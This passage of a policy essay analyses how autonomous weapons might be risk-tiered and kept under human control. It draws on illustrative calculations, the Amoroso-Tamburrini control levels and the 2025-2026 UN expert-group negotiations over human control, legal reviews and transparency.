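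Project Ploughshares would cover more, since its high-risk tier includes even less-lethal systems if they are capable of "immobilizing or causing reverberating effects on civilians". A jammer beside an airport would clearly be high-risk because it could interfere with the navigation of passenger aircraft. The US directive, by contrast, exempts a jammer aimed at equipment from senior review, because the directive classifies weapons by the kind of force and target. Both ratings are defensible, since jamming does little harm to its target but can be quite harmful to everyone else who uses the same frequencies.

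A smaller defect in the wording is that "immobilizing" could refer only to civilians or to anything. If it refers only to civilians, a system that nets drones over a firing range belongs in a lower tier. If it refers to anything, the system is high-risk because it immobilizes drones, even though this makes it safer than a warhead. The first reading is more sensible, but a treaty would have to specify it.

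### The same gun in two places

A simple calculation shows how much the setting can matter. A wrongful engagement here means that the weapon engages a civilian object. The number to expect is:

expected wrongful engagements = objects met × share that are civilian × chance that the weapon engages a civilian object

The figures in this table are invented. They describe one close-in gun during two deployments of equal length.

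| | Open sea | Beside a city |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects met | 200 | 5,000 |
| Share that are civilian | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Chance of engaging a civilian object | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Expected wrongful engagements | 0.002 | 3 |

The navy should expect one wrongful engagement per 500 deployments at sea and three per deployment beside the city. The gun and its error rate are the same in both places, but the risk beside the city is 1,500 times as high because the gun encounters 25 times as many objects and the civilian share is 60 times as large.

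If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement is about 0.2% at sea and 95% beside the city. In Blanchard and colleagues' matrix, a weapon that could do major harm would be low-risk at sea and extreme-risk beside the city.

Keeping the gun away from the city would be much easier than compensating with a more accurate one. To make the gun as safe beside the city as it was at sea, engineers would have to reduce its error rate from one in a thousand to about one in 1.5 million. Proving that they had succeeded would be even harder. As a rule of thumb, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below one in 1.5 million takes about 4.5 million.

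The calculation leaves out severity, so three wrongful engagements count the same whether they destroy hobby drones or passenger aircraft. It also assumes that the gun makes mistakes equally often in both places. An error rate measured at sea may well be too low near a city, where radars also pick up buildings, traffic and low-flying helicopters.

### How an approved weapon changes tier

In 2005 the US Army moved Phalanx from one of these settings to the other when it began using a trailer-mounted version in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases, including some in Baghdad. Rounds from this version explode in the air if they miss, so fewer land on people. Because the army had changed the targets, ammunition and surroundings, a rating based on the naval gun would have been little use in judging the danger to people living nearby.

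Well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Governments seldom publish their weapons reviews, and no state uses the Ploughshares tiers, so there is no official record of a weapon moving between them. However, it is clear enough how a weapon could change tiers.

A software update can change a weapon's error rate or the range of objects it reacts to. Suppose engineers lower the gun's minimum target speed so that it can stop slow drones, and the chance of engaging a civilian object rises from 0.001 to 0.02. Using the invented figures above, the expected number of wrongful engagements rises to 0.04 at sea and 60 beside the city. An owner who tested the update only at sea might reasonably think it harmless. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, records the concern that AI systems are updated continuously, so modifications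 should lead to new training and support for users. Systems that learn during use are harder to handle because they may change without anybody installing a new version.

A new target profile can have a more drastic effect. If the owner of a base-defence system adds the shape or heat of a human body to its profiles, the weapon moves directly into the prohibited category, perhaps without any visible change to the hardware. The ICRC warns that armed forces and armed groups may acquire or modify anti-personnel autonomous weapons in ways that make violations worse. It also warns that such weapons could spread to policing, where the law permits force only as a last resort. The ICRC's proposed ban would apply to weapons "designed or used" against people, so it would also cover a system converted to target people after approval.

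Using more units of a weapon raises the total risk even if the risk from each unit stays the same. With the invented figures for the open sea, 50 ships making ten deployments each would be expected to produce one wrongful engagement in total. The errors may not be independent, because a single flaw in software shared by every ship could cause many mistakes on the same day. The December 2025 draft by the UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, listed the number of engagements among the things states should limit. A later version left it out, and the United Nations transcript shows the ICRC supporting Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and others who wanted it restored.

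The last route is transfer to another user, who may be less well trained, follow different rules for opening fire and operate in more crowded surroundings. The December draft would have banned the transfer of autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but on 3 September the chair deleted the whole paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations could not accept the word "shall", which belongs in a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address the risks of transfer and diversion (when a weapon ends up with someone other than the intended recipient).

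Even the deleted paragraph would have done little about weapons that change tier. A naval gun can be used lawfully, so a state could still have sold one to a government that planned to place it beside a city. A rule covering such sales would have to require the seller to consider the buyer's plans.

### Reviewing modifications

A new legal review is the one safeguard against such changes that states have discussed in detail. Under the December 2025 draft, states should review any further development or modification with "a significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects, to ensure compliance with IHL. This would cover an important software update or a new target profile, but not obviously a state's decision to move an unmodified gun to a city, buy 500 more or sell some abroad.

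States disagreed over the provision in September. According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan supported it and argued that such reviews matter more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia called it superfluous, saying that a legal review already includes the procedure. On 3 September Russia again asked the group to delete it, and the United States said it could not accept the provision. The United Kingdom objected to the drafting, which it said implied that a modification itself had to comply with IHL. It wanted reviewers to ask instead how the modification affects the weapon's ability to be used lawfully.

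The United Nations transcript also shows that Brazil considered the paragraph "absolutely central" and recalled alternative wording the United States had once suggested. That wording would refer to substantial changes in the circumstances in which an autonomous weapon can lawfully be used. It seems better suited to risk tiers because it connects the review to the setting, but it might still apply only when somebody has modified the weapon.

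The chair set the paragraph aside for redrafting, and the group adopted its report the following evening, so the December sentence is not a reliable guide to what states agreed. According to the United Nations transcript, shortly before the adoption Turkey referred to legal reviews in paragraph 37 of the nearly final text but did not mention modifications.

Whatever the final wording, someone has to decide when a change is big enough to require a new review. On 3 September the chair replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material" to reduce ambiguity, but engineers probably wouldn't find the new word much easier to apply. If the threshold is so low that every update needs a full review, a correction that would make the weapon safer may reach the crew months late. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, whose developers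 also have to decide when an evolving program needs another legal assessment.

Reviews also depend on the state that carries them out. In the United Nations transcript, one delegate pointed out that some countries outside Additional Protocol I have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none. A state without a procedure is unlikely to notice that its weapon belongs in a stricter tier.

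### Whether risk belongs to the weapon or to its use

This supports a fairly basic objection to risk tiers for weapons. If moving a gun can multiply its risk by 1,500, the gun has no risk level of its own, and states should regulate how weapons are used instead. The law already works largely this way. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC told the experts that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, took a similar approach in workshops for delegates in Geneva. According to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, the workshops were built around realistic scenarios on which participants had to test the law.

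The objection goes too far if it means that the weapon's design is irrelevant. A target profile that represents people is dangerous almost anywhere, and a net does less damage than a warhead in the same place. But the objection is still a serious problem for any scheme that gives each model of weapon a single, fixed rating.

The best reply is to classify a weapon together with its authorised conditions of use. A navy would register Phalanx as low risk only with a particular software version, set to engage only missiles, outside ports and shipping lanes, on a stated number of ships. Using the gun against boats in a harbour would be a separate entry with a higher rating. A change to any of the conditions would suspend the authorisation until someone reassessed the risk. This would cover transfers and increases in numbers as well as software changes.

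States could start from the December draft by the GGE on LAWS, which included limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements, and would have kept autonomous weapons within a defined perimeter. Buchan (2026), a professor of international law, argues that weapons reviews should help inform commanders how they can lawfully use complex technologies such as AI. Such a review could produce the conditions that a risk rating needs. But the GGE's measures contain no figures. As the ICRC noted, they set no maximum area or period, so each state would still have to choose its own.

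Conditions can also fail when they matter most. In October 2000, suicide bombers in a small boat killed 17 American sailors on the destroyer USS Cole while it was refuelling in the port of Aden. A captain who remembers that attack may want the gun ready in harbour, exactly where the low-risk authorisation forbids it. The navy could approve a stricter harbour mode in advance, with a person confirming every target, but it would then have to trust crews to switch modes or build the switch into the weapon.

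Other governments would find these conditions hard to check. They can see the gun on the deck, and perhaps how many ships carry one, but they cannot see the speed setting, the software version or the captain's orders. With the invented figures above, those details could make the difference between a low risk and an extreme one.

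## What clear human control would require

Settings and orders also determine how much control people have over a weapon. Project Ploughshares would require "demonstrable human control in time and space" over high-risk weapons, while control over moderate- and low-risk weapons "must be clear". States would have to prohibit any weapon that failed its tier's standard, so the requirement would be binding even in the low tier, though its strictness depends on what "clear" means.

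The high-risk standard adds a requirement for proof and a reference to time and space. If the lower standard drops only the proof, a low-risk gun still needs limits on where and for how long it operates. If both are dropped, a crew might meet the lower standard without any such limits.

### Three readings of "clear"

The least demanding reading is named responsibility, which means a particular person answers for the weapon. A navy could comply by naming an officer in the orders for each watch and leaving no gap at handovers. This is harder in the kind of network Sari describes on EJIL: Talk!, where the sensor and the firing device may change from one engagement to the next, because the orders would have to name someone for each engagement rather than each device.

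Naming a responsible person is useful after something goes wrong. According to the United Nations transcript, Panama told the UN experts in their final week that human control is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation. But being named in the orders gives a person no influence over the weapon. If naming someone counted as human control, almost any state could comply for almost any weapon, and a ban on weapons without human control would prohibit almost nothing.

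A stricter reading would require people to set limits before activation on which targets the weapon may engage, where, for how long and how many times. For a ship's gun, the orders might permit automatic fire only at objects above a certain speed, within a few kilometres of the ship, for the next two hours. The navy would also have to decide who may change these limits and what the gun does when it reaches one. A mine with no timer would not meet this standard because nobody has limited how long it stays active.

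The cap on engagements is valuable because it limits mistaken attacks even when nobody knows the error rate. Suppose a fault makes a weapon treat every helicopter as a missile. With a cap of two, it can attack at most two helicopters before a person has to authorise more. The same cap could be fatal to a ship facing ten missiles, so a navy would want a much higher cap for a ship's last line of defence. A low cap is better suited to weapons that search for targets.

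The strictest reading requires that people outside the unit, such as military inspectors, a court or another government, can check that somebody exercised control. They would need the orders, the settings, a record of what the operator did and some assurance that nobody had altered the files. The experts' December 2025 draft asked only for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents.

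Governments would have a serious reason to refuse foreign inspectors, because an enemy who knew the minimum target speed at which a gun opens fire could fly just below it. If "clear" required verification by other states, the ban might therefore cover nearly every autonomous weapon now in service, including the least dangerous. It would also be hard to say what "demonstrable" adds in the high-risk tier.

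The most sensible interpretation seems to be that clear human control requires a named person to be responsible and limits to be set in advance, with outside verification left to the high-risk tier. Neither condition is enough alone, because a named officer may have no power over the limits, and there may be nobody to enforce them. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, similarly divides "meaningful human control" into decision-making, technological and operational components. But the wording leaves room for a state to argue that limits on area and duration are optional below the high-risk tier, because "in time and space" appears only in the high-risk standard.

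### Levels of control that depend on the weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a more precise scheme in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a 2019 report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics and other experts. They begin with the purpose of human control and give it three roles.

Human control should act as a fail-safe that prevents a weapon from breaking international humanitarian law (IHL), even in situations its designers did not foresee. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that machine-learning systems can make strange mistakes that a human operator would easily notice.

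Control should also make somebody accountable. After an unlawful strike, the commander, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon could each say they played only a limited part in the decision or could not have predicted the result. A war crime generally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, so a court might find that nobody had the required state of mind. This is another weakness of naming a responsible officer in the orders, because that officer may be the wrong person to convict.

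The remaining role is moral agency. Amoroso and Tamburrini hold that a person, not a machine, should make decisions that affect people's lives, physical integrity and property.

They propose "if-then" rules rather than a single formula for achieving all this. Each rule considers the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works, then assigns one of five levels of control, slightly adapted from a list by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The Dutch government's approach, which located control in the planning of an attack, seems too permissive to them if the weapon then searches for targets among civilians. Requiring the same close control over every weapon seems too restrictive, because some defensive systems are acceptable with less.

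| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Does not choose targets | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Suggests targets | Chooses which to attack |
| 3 | Selects targets | Must approve them before the attack |
| 4 | Selects and engages targets | Supervises and can abort the attack |
| 5 | Selects and engages targets to achieve goals set beforehand | Nothing further after activation |

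Levels 1 and 2 are the default. An autonomous weapon acts at level 4 or 5 when it uses its autonomy, so the default rule in effect requires that autonomy to stay off unless states have agreed on an exception.

Level 3 may be enough when people have already chosen and mapped the targets during planning. It may also be enough for targets that appear unexpectedly, if the surroundings are well structured and a human confirms that no civilians or civilian objects are present. Level 4 may be enough for systems that defend places or vehicles with people in them. Amoroso and Tamburrini's examples are Phalanx, the German MANTIS and Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets.

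Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming all make a weapon's behaviour less predictable, so they are reasons for tighter control, closer to levels 1 and 2, wherever the weapon operates. Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful human control.

States could use this scheme to define "clear". For a low-risk naval gun, clear control would mean that a supervisor can abort the attack. Under the Ploughshares proposal, a state might rate its own weapon low-risk and relax its control. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules instead keep a new weapon under strict control by default until other states agree to relax it. If those states decide by consensus, however, a single rival could block an exception for a harmless system.

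Level 4 is also less reassuring for Phalanx than it looks. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second does so in less than six. In that time, a supervisor has to notice that the gun has selected the wrong target, decide to stop it and act. In the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate said that a person is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully when air defences have only seconds.

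The power to abort is more useful against a slow aircraft, or for stopping a faulty gun before its next mistake. Against fast missiles, people exercise control mostly by deciding beforehand whether to turn on automatic mode, and by keeping civilian traffic away. The exception for Phalanx therefore seems to depend at least as much on its targets and surroundings as on the supervisor. CNA (2018), a US research organisation that studies military operations, reaches a compatible conclusion from recent battlefields, arguing that control over the final trigger pull will not be enough to protect civilians.

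### Paragraph 36 and how it changed

The UN's GGE on LAWS tried to specify human control for all the weapons its text covers, without dividing them into tiers. Its December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures by which states "should" ensure it. That passage developed into what is now paragraph 36 of the 2026 elements.

| Measure in December 2025 | What happened to it in 2026 |
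| --- | --- |
| A responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations | A measure on human judgment was still in the chair's draft in the final week |
| Effects that users can anticipate and control, with limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements | The group dropped the number of engagements |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system without human intervention | The group removed or weakened it |
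| Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction | Still in the chair's draft in the final week |
| Operation within a defined perimeter and only against military objects | The restriction to military objectives by nature had gone by July |

The South Korean news magazine article *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (한겨레21, 2026) compares the June draft with the final report and finds that the cap on engagements was removed. Without the cap, the number of mistakes a faulty weapon can make depends on its ammunition, its time limit and how quickly somebody intervenes.

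It is less certain what happened to the rule on mission parameters. The June version required a human to make or approve any substantial change to a system's targets or mission parameters. According to 한겨레21, the final report no longer contains this rule. But the United Nations transcript shows that, hours before the adoption, Turkey said it understood paragraph 36(d) to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had already authorised. A weaker provision on parameters therefore probably survived.

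The magazine also reports that the group deleted the provision on reviewing modified weapons. The deletion weakens preset limits, because a software update can make a limit inadequate even if the numbers in the orders stay the same.

Another deletion affected the most direct statement of control over effects. Earlier drafts prohibited using autonomous weapons if people could not anticipate and limit their effects in an attack "as required by IHL". Israel wanted to keep only the word "limited". According to 한겨레21, Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable assessment of expected harm based on available information, but does not make foreseeing a weapon's effects a condition of lawful use. The United States considered the prohibition redundant. Austria replied that the prohibition had long been in the text without objection and fully reflected existing law.

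Israel is right that commanders do not need perfect foresight. But the prohibition required only as much anticipation as IHL already does, so it seems to have imposed no extra burden.

The most contested change replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Pakistan had distinguished judgment from control in September 2025. Judgment means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to carry out those decisions, for instance by starting or stopping an attack or changing its target.

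Israel supported the new wording because some might read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate said people can exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating parameters and the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also favoured the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only part of the controls that lawful use may require.

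The United States had gone further in 2025, saying that human control was a new term and not an IHL requirement, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that monitors the talks. The United States wanted the experts to spell out existing legal duties and the measures that help to fulfil them.

Portugal and Pakistan feared that the new word order would allow a machine to exercise control without human involvement. Greece also preferred the old order, but accepted the new one because the draft also made clear that humans exercise control. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended attaching "human" to both nouns.

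Software that disables a drone when it crosses a boundary is a form of control. It carries out a human decision if an officer drew the boundary, but it leaves people with much less control if another program drew the boundary and no person checked it. The British argument works when an officer drew the boundary, but the phrase "control and human judgment" does not by itself exclude the other case.

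States also disagreed about whether the measures are mandatory. Bangladesh complained that phrases like "can limit" and "taking into account" could make safeguards optional. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC said every measure is required, though the details vary with the weapon and the attack. Canada thought the measures should depend on context and were neither existing nor cumulative obligations.

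The United Nations transcript gives some indication of the result. Turkey named six paragraphs as using "must", but not paragraph 36, although it said its list was incomplete. The chair later described the adopted text as containing a "requirement" of control and human judgment, together with relevant measures. A text can require control and still let states choose among the measures.

A week after the adoption, Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. The argument may well reopen. In November, states agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

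### Who chooses the form of control

Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with IHL, but told the September preparatory meeting that states should decide its "specific forms and methods", according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey made the narrower claim that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control during every phase of use. This leaves states considerable freedom over the form of control, although Turkey did not claim that this freedom is unlimited.

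There is a reasonable case for some freedom in how human control is achieved. A submarine out of radio contact cannot use the same arrangement as a gun on a staffed base, and a treaty that prescribed a particular button or screen would soon be out of date. Legal duties often specify a result and leave the method to the people who have to achieve it.

A state could, however, choose only named responsibility. Other states could then call its control inadequate, but they would have no agreed minimum to compare it with. Austria warned the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine international law.

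The ICRC's position allows more national choice than Russia's objection to new restrictions might suggest. The ICRC would require limits on area and duration for every autonomous weapon, but accepts that the experts' text sets no figures. A navy could choose a limit of two hours or six, depending on the attack, but it would have to set one. For the lower tiers, this is probably better than either a uniform number or complete national discretion, though a state could still abuse it by choosing absurdly generous limits.

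### An anti-radar munition that nobody can recall

A loitering munition that attacks radars is a difficult case for all these standards. Israel's Harpy NG, for example, can circle for up to nine hours while it searches for radar signals. Such a munition compares the signals it receives with a stored list, and when it finds a match, it dives at the source and explodes. Suppose one model has no radio link after launch, so nobody can redirect or recall it.

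The risk this weapon poses to civilians can change after launch, because a radar on a lorry can move and its crew may park it beside a hospital while the munition is in the air. The weapon might at first seem lower-tier because its target profile represents equipment rather than people, military radars are military objectives by nature, and a strike over an uninhabited coast might endanger no civilians.

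It is easy to name a responsible person, because an officer signs the launch order. The officer can also set limits in advance by loading only the signals of certain air-defence radars, drawing a search area and setting a time at which the munition destroys itself. Each munition can make only one engagement because it explodes when it strikes, but the officer would still need to limit how many to launch.

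These limits may satisfy the wording without providing much control. A lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can cover 360 kilometres in nine hours, but only ten in 15 minutes. If groups of civilians enter the search area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one group arrives is 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59%, during a nine-hour flight and 1 − e^(−0.025), or about 2.5%, during a 15-minute flight. The figures are invented, but they show why a time limit has to be short enough for the information used at launch to remain reliable.

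Outside inspectors could confirm from the launch order and the mission file that the officer set the limits, but they might never learn whether the munition stayed within them. A munition with no link cannot send back a recording of its last minutes, and the explosion is likely to destroy any recording on board.

Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules, the munition would be unacceptable. They require level 1 or 2 for loitering, but this model operates at level 5 because nobody can approve or veto its choice of target. They would rule out a ten-minute search over an empty coast as well as a nine-hour search near towns. That seems too strict for the shorter search, which differs little from firing an ordinary missile at a small area where only enemy radars could be.

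The December draft would have been more lenient. It called for states to be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" equip it with a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a timer could replace a recall signal. A timer limits how long a mistake can last, but it does not let anyone respond to new information, as a recall signal does.

Whether a munition can be recalled matters for the duty to take precautions, which includes calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful. An officer who sees a targeted radar stop beside a hospital cannot call off a munition that has no recall function. The duty requires only feasible precautions, but it also covers the choice of weapon. If circumstances are likely to change and a recallable munition is available, choosing one that cannot be recalled is hard to defend.

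British experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that armed forces take this problem seriously. An early version searched for targets by itself within an area the operator had designated. Although the missile could not loiter, presetting an area did not give the operator enough control under the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force therefore sought a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

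Eklund reports in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that central actors disagree about whether operators must always be able to cancel an operation. She concludes that meaningful human control is still too poorly defined to be the basis of regulation. For moderate- and low-risk weapons, a workable rule might base the need for recall on how much could change between launch and impact. The anti-radar munition could then be acceptable without recall if it flew for a few minutes over an empty coast, but not if it flew for nine hours near a town.

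### Whether lower risk permits weaker control

A more basic objection is that the IHL duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind a commander equally whether a weapon is low-risk or high-risk. If "clear" control requires less than these duties, the scheme encourages states to break the law, but if it requires as much, the standard may seem redundant.

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) supports the premise of this objection because it proposes that the duties to understand a weapon and limit its use should apply to all systems.

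One reply is that control can vary in form without becoming less adequate. On the open sea, a speed threshold and an empty exclusion zone may be enough to distinguish a missile from civilian traffic, while near a city the duty of distinction may require a person to confirm each target. The legal duty is the same in both places, but it is easier to meet at sea because fewer civilians are nearby. The phrase "context-appropriate" in the December draft expressed this idea without requiring risk tiers.

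This seems right, but although a low rating may explain why a simple arrangement is adequate in particular circumstances, it cannot make that arrangement adequate when the circumstances change. If a ship enters a crowded harbour, its captain needs different controls immediately, even if nobody has updated the gun's tier.

The contrast between "demonstrable" and "clear" could also be a difference in evidence. Control would have to be adequate in every tier, but only users of high-risk weapons would have to prove it to outsiders. Similarly, small and large businesses both have to keep honest accounts, but the law may require only the large ones to hire an outside auditor. This reading of the Ploughshares scheme is the most charitable one, and it avoids weakening IHL.

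If low-risk weapons are exempt from inspection, a state that wrongly rates a gun low-risk escapes the inspection most likely to expose the error. An internal record would therefore be useful even for low-risk weapons, so that military lawyers can at least find out who set the weapon's limits and whether the crew followed them.

Whether a binding standard of clear control would be redundant depends on what IHL already requires. The standard would add a new obligation, even for low-risk weapons, if the United States is right that human control is not an existing legal requirement. If the ICRC is right that users must already control a weapon's effects, the standard could still be useful by specifying how. IHL does not expressly require a navy to name an officer for each watch or to put a time limit on a gun's automatic mode. A rule requiring both would be modest, and most well-run crews could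 probably meet it without buying new equipment.

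## What transparency about a weapon's functioning would require

A log of who set a gun's limits makes the gun's use more transparent only to people allowed to read the log. Project Ploughshares doesn't specify who should receive information under its transparency rule or what that information should include. The rule might therefore require a state only to give its crews a manual, or it might require the state to send every other government a test report. The second duty would be far more burdensome and meet far more resistance.

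### Four audiences

Operators and commanders need information they can use before and during an attack. The crew of a drone interceptor needs to know what triggers it, in which conditions it makes mistakes, what it does when it loses a signal and how to stop it. A commander deciding whether to turn on automatic mode also needs to know which harmless objects resemble the target. Neither needs the source code, which nobody could read in the seconds before an interception. In a March 2026 statement to the UN experts, Stop Killer Robots (2026) called users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful human control. That seems the right level of detail, since a crew mostly needs to know what the weapon will do.

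The military lawyers who review a weapon for the state, and the engineers who advise them, need the full test data, including failed trials that a manufacturer's summary might leave out. If the weapon uses machine learning, they need to know what the training data contained, because a model trained on drones over a desert may do badly over a town. They also need a record of changes to the weapon, so they can tell whether an earlier approval still covers the current version. Reviewers can usually see secret material without much added risk, but if the state buys the weapon from abroad, the seller may refuse to provide it.

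Other states want to know whether the owner has put the weapon in the right tier and is following the rules for it. Allies who fly in the same airspace also need practical details, such as which signals the weapon treats as friendly, but rivals will get much less. The United Kingdom told the experts on 2 September 2026 that a voluntary exchange of practice on legal reviews could build international confidence in the standards states apply, according to the United Nations transcript. This may be true, but an account of how a ministry conducts its reviews contains no information about any particular weapon.

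Different members of the public need different information. Residents near a base need a phone number to call and a warning that flying a drone there is dangerous, similar to the notices Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires. Legislators and journalists need accident figures and enough detail about the target profile to judge whether the government's risk rating is plausible. If a weapon kills someone by mistake, the family will want to know what happened, and nobody can tell them unless the weapon or its crew recorded it at the time.

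### Five properties that are easy to confuse

The UN experts argued about whether autonomous weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable, explainable and understandable. The United Kingdom pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments use them widely. On 3 September, a speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions of the first four terms. The table paraphrases them from the United Nations transcript and adds an everyday definition of understandability. The examples are invented.

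| Property | Meaning | A weapon that has it but lacks another property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | How likely the weapon is to work correctly and have the expected effects | Software sorts 999 of 1,000 vehicles correctly, but nobody can explain which features it relies on |
| Predictability | Whether people can anticipate what the weapon will do in foreseeable conditions | A radar mistakes geese for drones every evening, so its behaviour is predictable but unreliable |
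| Traceability | Whether people can record and later reconstruct the weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour | A log lets investigators replay a mistaken strike exactly, but they still can't explain the software's choice |
| Explainability | Whether people can understand the weapon's inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance | A mine explodes under a known weight, but it leaves no trace of what set it off |
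| Understandability | Whether a particular person can grasp what the weapon will do from the information available | A simple screen shows the crew what the gun will shoot at, but the gun often jams |

A weapon can also be reliable without being predictable enough for its user. Suppose an anti-radar munition almost always hits an enemy radar, but the officer who launches it cannot tell which of 20 radars it will hit. If one of them is next to a school, the high success rate does not help the officer judge the likely civilian harm.

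Unlike the other properties, understandability depends on the person. An engineer given a week may be able to explain exactly why an interceptor chose a target, but the same explanation would be useless to the interceptor's crew.

The proposed definitions overlap. Nottingham's definition of predictability refers to "reliably anticipating" a weapon's behaviour, and its definition of explainability refers to understanding. The United Kingdom saw an overlap between traceability and explainability. In its view, "traceable" generally means that people can reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not that they can trace a weapon back to an accountable person. It suggested simplifying the text by referring only to explainability. Pakistan saw traceability as closely linked to accountability and doubted that states could ensure one without the other.

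The British simplification would have kept "explainable" but lost the separate requirement that a weapon be "traceable". How a pressure mine works is easy to explain, but without a record, investigators may never find out whether a soldier or a farmer set it off. The chair's next draft instead kept "traceable" and dropped "explainable".

### How the duty changed in the UN drafts

The four terms appeared in some drafts and not others over at least a year and a half. In a briefing note, Article 36 (2025) listed all four among the core elements that the experts' draft of early 2025 already reflected. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS no longer included them and relied on practical measures instead. Under this draft, states should test a weapon, including in realistic simulations, and train and instruct commanders and operators, to ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities,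 limitations and anticipated effects. States should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".

These measures are for informing the weapon's own users. The draft had no measure for informing the public, and its only measure for informing other states was the voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". A state could follow every recommendation in the draft without telling anyone outside its armed forces how a weapon works.

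The July 2026 draft again included the four properties. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in the operation and functioning of autonomous weapons. The ICRC wanted to keep the paragraph because it helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice, along with the prohibition on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Understandability was not among the four, although the paragraph's opening words still included the idea.

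During the final week, several states asked how predictable a weapon would have to be. Singapore, Australia and France favoured qualifying the requirement with "adequately" or "sufficiently". Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, while the United Kingdom thought simulations unnecessary if a state could establish a weapon's performance by other means. According to the United Nations transcript, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security regretted the removal of "variable" from the phrase about test environments. Without that word, a state might test an interceptor only in clear desert air and then use it in coastal fog.

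The same speaker suggested a way to keep the substance of 39(c) if states could not agree on the paragraph itself. The prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects already covered predictability, the paragraphs on testing and bias covered reliability, and the requirement of understanding covered explainability. Only traceability was not properly covered elsewhere, so the speaker proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. The plan was sensible, but it depended on the other paragraphs staying in the text, and the group later removed the prohibition that was supposed to cover predictability.

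On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and explained a change to paragraph 39. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so states would ensure only that a weapon's use and effects "can be understood". Under the December wording, a state fell short if its operators did not understand the weapon. Now a state that does not follow the recommendation on training might meet the requirement with a manual that no operator has read.

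The revised draft also dropped explainability, which Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted. The United States preferred to delete the rest of 39(c). Israel agreed, objecting especially to "traceable" because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Seven states, including Switzerland, Ireland and Pakistan, spoke in favour of keeping the remaining concepts, though most were willing to adjust the wording. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with IHL, for instance when assessing civilian harm, if it could not predict the effects of the system it wanted to use.

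The United States also wanted these measures tied more clearly to compliance with IHL. Ireland, Pakistan and Switzerland were open to this, but Switzerland warned that measures expressed with "should" might also serve purposes beyond existing law. Informing the public is an example, because IHL requires attackers to give warnings in some circumstances but does not generally require a state to publish a weapon's error rate.

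The revised draft also weakened the measures that would help outsiders after an accident. It kept the December draft's internal mechanisms but dropped any mention of investigation, reporting or action, and the United Kingdom observed that the sentence now seemed to lack an object. Russia wanted to replace "must" with "are encouraged to". The United States proposed "need to" because it did not consider the measure an existing legal duty.

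EJIL: Talk! records that the experts adopted their final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, the next day. Presenting it a week later, the chair said that its measures for reducing risk are "underpinned by a requirement" that a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances can be understood, according to the United Nations transcript. The report therefore kept the weaker form of the understandability requirement. The chair did not mention predictability, reliability or traceability, but the presentation was too brief to show how the report treats them.

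The United Nations transcript records Turkey's condition that the report does not require states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. This is only one state's understanding, but it probably describes fairly well what the others thought they had accepted. The condition does not rule out disclosing a weapon's target profile, test results and accidents, unless "proprietary technologies" is read broadly enough to cover them.

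The wording may change again, because the instrument that countries agreed in November to "elaborate" has no settled content or legal status (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

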